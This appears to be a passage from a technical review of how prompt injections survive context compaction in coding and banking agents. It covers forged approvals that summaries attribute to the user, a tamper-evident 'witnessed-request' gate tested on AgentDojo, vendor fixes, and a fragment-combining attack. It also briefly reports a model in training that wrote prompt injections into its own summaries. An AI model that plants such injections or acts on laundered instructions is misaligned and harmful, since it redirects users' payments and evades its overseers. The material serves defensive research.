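For a given text t, the authoriser admits the payment with some probability g(t), which cannot depend on who wrote the text. So p_L and p_A are averages of g under two distributions. They differ most when g is 1 for every text that is more likely to be genuine and 0 for the rest, and the difference then equals the total variation distance. Changing the prompt or using a better model cannot raise the difference above this limit without information beyond the text.

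Suppose, for illustration, that notices differ only in whether they include a tenancy reference, which 60% of genuine notices and 50% of forged ones do. The distance is

½ (|0.6 − 0.5| + |0.4 − 0.5|) = 0.1.

If the attacker includes the reference in 60% of forged notices, the distance falls to 0. The table shows what four rules would then admit.

| Authoriser's rule | Genuine notices admitted | Forged notices admitted, distance 0.1 | Forged notices admitted, distance 0 |
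|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all notices | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Admit notices with a reference | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Also admit seven in eight of the others | 95% | 94% | 95% |
| Admit all notices | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a distance of 0.1, the second rule achieves the largest possible difference, but it refuses 40% of genuine notices and admits 50% of forged ones. At a distance of 0, the authoriser can block forged notices only by blocking genuine ones just as often, whatever rule it uses.

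The theorem doesn't require an authoriser to accept either kind. In the rent example, the authoriser should have refused any account from a notice because the user had already named the payee. But it could do this only if it knew which account came from the user, and after compaction the only evidence was the summary's wording. GPT-5.5 used that evidence better than GPT-4o, but still accepted the attacker's account in more than half the cases.

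### When authorship disappears before the summary

Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested the compaction code and prompts of nine coding agents. Five of them turn the conversation into a single string before summarising it, and the summarising model can then mistake outside text for something the user wrote. In 15 trials of each, the summary attributed a forged approval to the user 87 to 100% of the time. The other four, including Codex, record each speaker in a separate field, and none of their 60 summaries made this mistake.

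Codex therefore preserves authorship while the model reads the conversation, but loses it when inserting the finished summary as a user message. Fixing only the first stage would protect against forged approvals but would not stop the landlord's notice from reaching the authoriser as the user's request.

Further compaction didn't correct the errors. In 54 chains of five successive compactions, a forged approval that entered the first summary remained in every later one. In a live test, pi, one of the five vulnerable agents, ran the attacker's code in three of six sessions with the forged text and in none of the five comparison sessions without it.

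Dabirsiaghi also tested a way to check a summary after the model writes it. The harness still has the user's real messages, so ordinary code can compare them with the claims the summary attributes to the user. The best setting caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly demoted 2% of legitimate content. Requiring an exact match caught nearly all of the false attributions but demoted 72 to 100% of legitimate content, because summaries normally paraphrase. An attacker who imitates the user's wording would probably evade the looser check, but Dabirsiaghi did not test this.

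### Carrying the user's words unchanged

Fei and colleagues avoid this comparison by giving the authoriser only the user's original messages, while the agent still reads the summary. Unlike PPMF, which labels the claims in a summary, this design does not need to work out where any part of the summary came from.

Their witnessed-request gate works in three steps:

1. **On arrival:** the harness numbers each user message and adds a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only someone with a secret key can produce. For message i in session s, the tag is wᵢ = MAC(s, i, origin, text).
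2. **At compaction:** a trusted program copies every tagged message without changing a byte. It adds a second tag, σ = MAC(s, b, m, R), where b is the number of the compaction, m the number of messages and R the ordered list of messages with their tags.
3. **At the next request:** the gate verifies all the tags, confirms that the messages run from 1 to m, and compares m with the harness's current count. It then passes the messages to the model that writes the policy.

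If any check fails, the authoriser installs an empty policy, which permits no tool calls.

MemLineage also signs individual records, but here the second tag covers the whole sequence. This matters when the harness saves a session or memory in a file that the agent can write to, since an agent under an attacker's influence could alter the file. Suppose the user has sent three messages:

1. My landlord's account ends in 2068.
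2. Pay the rent on the 1st.
3. Don't pay it this month, I've already paid by cheque.

| Change to the saved messages | What the policy might then permit | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| A forged message naming another account replaces message 1 | Paying the attacker | The tag on each message |
| A copy of message 2 replaces message 3 | A payment the user cancelled | The tag on the ordered list |
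| Message 3 is missing | A payment the user cancelled | The count of messages |
| The whole list comes from an earlier compaction or another session | Actions based on an old request | The session and compaction numbers |

Each of the first three checks is necessary. A copy of message 2 has a valid tag, so checking each message separately would not detect the duplicate. If message 3 is missing when the program makes the list, the remaining two messages are genuine and in order, and only the harness's count shows that one is missing.

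Ordinary compaction can also lose restrictions in practice. In *Governance Decay* (2026), an attacker who could only supply text for the agent to read caused summaries to omit restrictions. Across seven models, agents then broke the omitted restriction in 26 to 28% of cases, depending on the attack. The witnessed-request gate would preserve a restriction the user had typed, at least for the authoriser.

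Fei and colleagues prove that the authoriser receives either the user's complete messages in their original order or nothing. An attacker can therefore make the gate refuse everything but cannot use the summary to change what it permits. The proof assumes that the agent cannot access the keys and counters and that the harness identifies the user's messages correctly. As in FIDES, anything the user pastes into the chat counts as the user's own.

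### What happened in 40 attacked runs

The researchers reran 40 attacked AgentDojo tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Each row gives the number of runs out of 40.

| Source of the policy | What the agent reads | Policies that name the attacker | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Latest request only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 18 |
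| Gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Gate | User's messages, no summary | 0 | 1 | 26 |
| User's request, no compaction | Full conversation | 1 | 2 | 27 |

With the gate in place and the agent reading a summary, no attack succeeded in 40 runs, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. One attack succeeded when the agent read only the user's messages, but it had also succeeded without compaction, so compaction did not cause it.

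Depending on how the agent received the summary, five or six of the 40 policies behind the gate still allowed the attacker's action because the user's request hadn't specified the recipient. The agent didn't complete the attack in any of these cases.

The gate accounts for little of the gain in usefulness. Presenting the summary as a tool result raised the number of completed tasks from 13 to 19 with the gate, and the agent completed 18 without it. The agent did best with no summary at all, probably because AgentDojo's tasks are short enough to redo from the user's messages. Without a summary, an agent that had spent hours changing a program would lose its record of that work. Even in these short tasks, the number completed fell from 26 to 22 after a second compaction.

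The researchers also ran eight attacks on the gate itself, including forged, replayed, reordered and missing messages, each on 76 banking conversations. In all 608 trials, the authoriser received either the user's exact messages or nothing. A version without the message count accepted incomplete lists in all 76 conversations. Like MemLineage's scripted tests, these deterministic checks mainly confirm that the software follows its design.

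Checking the messages took 0.25 to 0.40 milliseconds per request. The harness stores two short keys and three counters for each session, and a 32-byte tag for each message and compaction. The authoriser also needs a model to write a new policy for every request, which Progent's original arrangement avoids. Fei and colleagues have not yet built the gate into a commercial product.

### What vendors have changed

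OpenAI began addressing the problem in Codex before the paper appeared. Guardian, a Codex reviewer, checks actions with side effects against what the user has authorised. A change on 31 August 2026 preserved Guardian's evidence across compaction, and another on 15 October attributed summaries to the assistant instead of the user. Fei and colleagues tested versions before and after the October change, using summaries they had rewritten to list a payment to the attacker as pending. The earlier version approved 5 of 33 payments, and the later one approved none.

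The researchers built their own filter on the same principle, which kept the user's messages and excluded anything marked as a summary. Inside a single running program, it gave the authoriser exactly the same text as the gate did in all 40 runs. It failed when the records passed through a file the agent could write to, because it accepted replayed messages. If the harness keeps the user's messages where the agent can't write, a filter like this is enough without the tags.

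Claude Code's auto mode uses a model instead of a human to review actions. Auto mode is now the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic says the reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. If the reviewer treats a compaction summary as a user message, it has the same weakness as the authorisers in Fei and colleagues' study, which did not test this. Claude Code marks its summaries in the session file, so its software could distinguish them from user messages.

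OpenClaw describes a safer way to hand a conversation to Codex, in which summaries stay quoted as earlier context, separate from the current request. Dabirsiaghi has filed security advisories with the maintainers of all five vulnerable coding agents.

Misattribution can also happen without an attacker. Fei and colleagues cite a Codex user who reported that a summary had turned the assistant's plan into the user's authorisation. They also cite an OpenAI report that a model in training wrote prompt injections into its own summaries. *Safe to Check, Unsafe to Use* (Liu, Zhang and She, 2026) describes an attack in which the summarising model combines fragments that look harmless on their own into a malicious instruction. Checking each fragment before compaction would miss it. The witnessed-request gate would keep the combined instruction away from the authoriser, but the agent would still read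 it and could act on it wherever the policy allowed.

### When the user's words don't contain the answer

The user's own messages may lack necessary details. If the agent proposes a payment and she replies "yes, do that", her message doesn't contain the account or the amount, and the gate withholds the agent's proposal. A policy based on her words would have to refuse the payment or leave its details open. The harness could avoid this by having her approve the exact payment, as TMA-NM does.

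The problem is harder when the user deliberately leaves a value to a document, for example by asking the agent to pay the account given in her landlord's latest notice. Her message is authentic, but it doesn't show whether the notice is genuine. The gate tags the same user messages whether the landlord or an attacker wrote the notice, so the text-only bound still applies. When the user asked for whatever change the notice requested, the policies GPT-4o derived from her words never allowed the attacker's account, while GPT-5.5's allowed it in 8 of 80 sessions. An authoriser that refuses such payments is safe, but it also refuses them when the notice is genuine.

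To do better, the software has to authenticate the notice's source. The gate lets an operator designate trusted tools, then tags their output like the user's messages. This trust has to apply to individual fields, as FIDES's labels for emails do. A signature from the landlord's own system would let the authoriser tell a genuine notice from an outsider's forgery, even if their wording were identical, but it wouldn't prove that the account number was correct.
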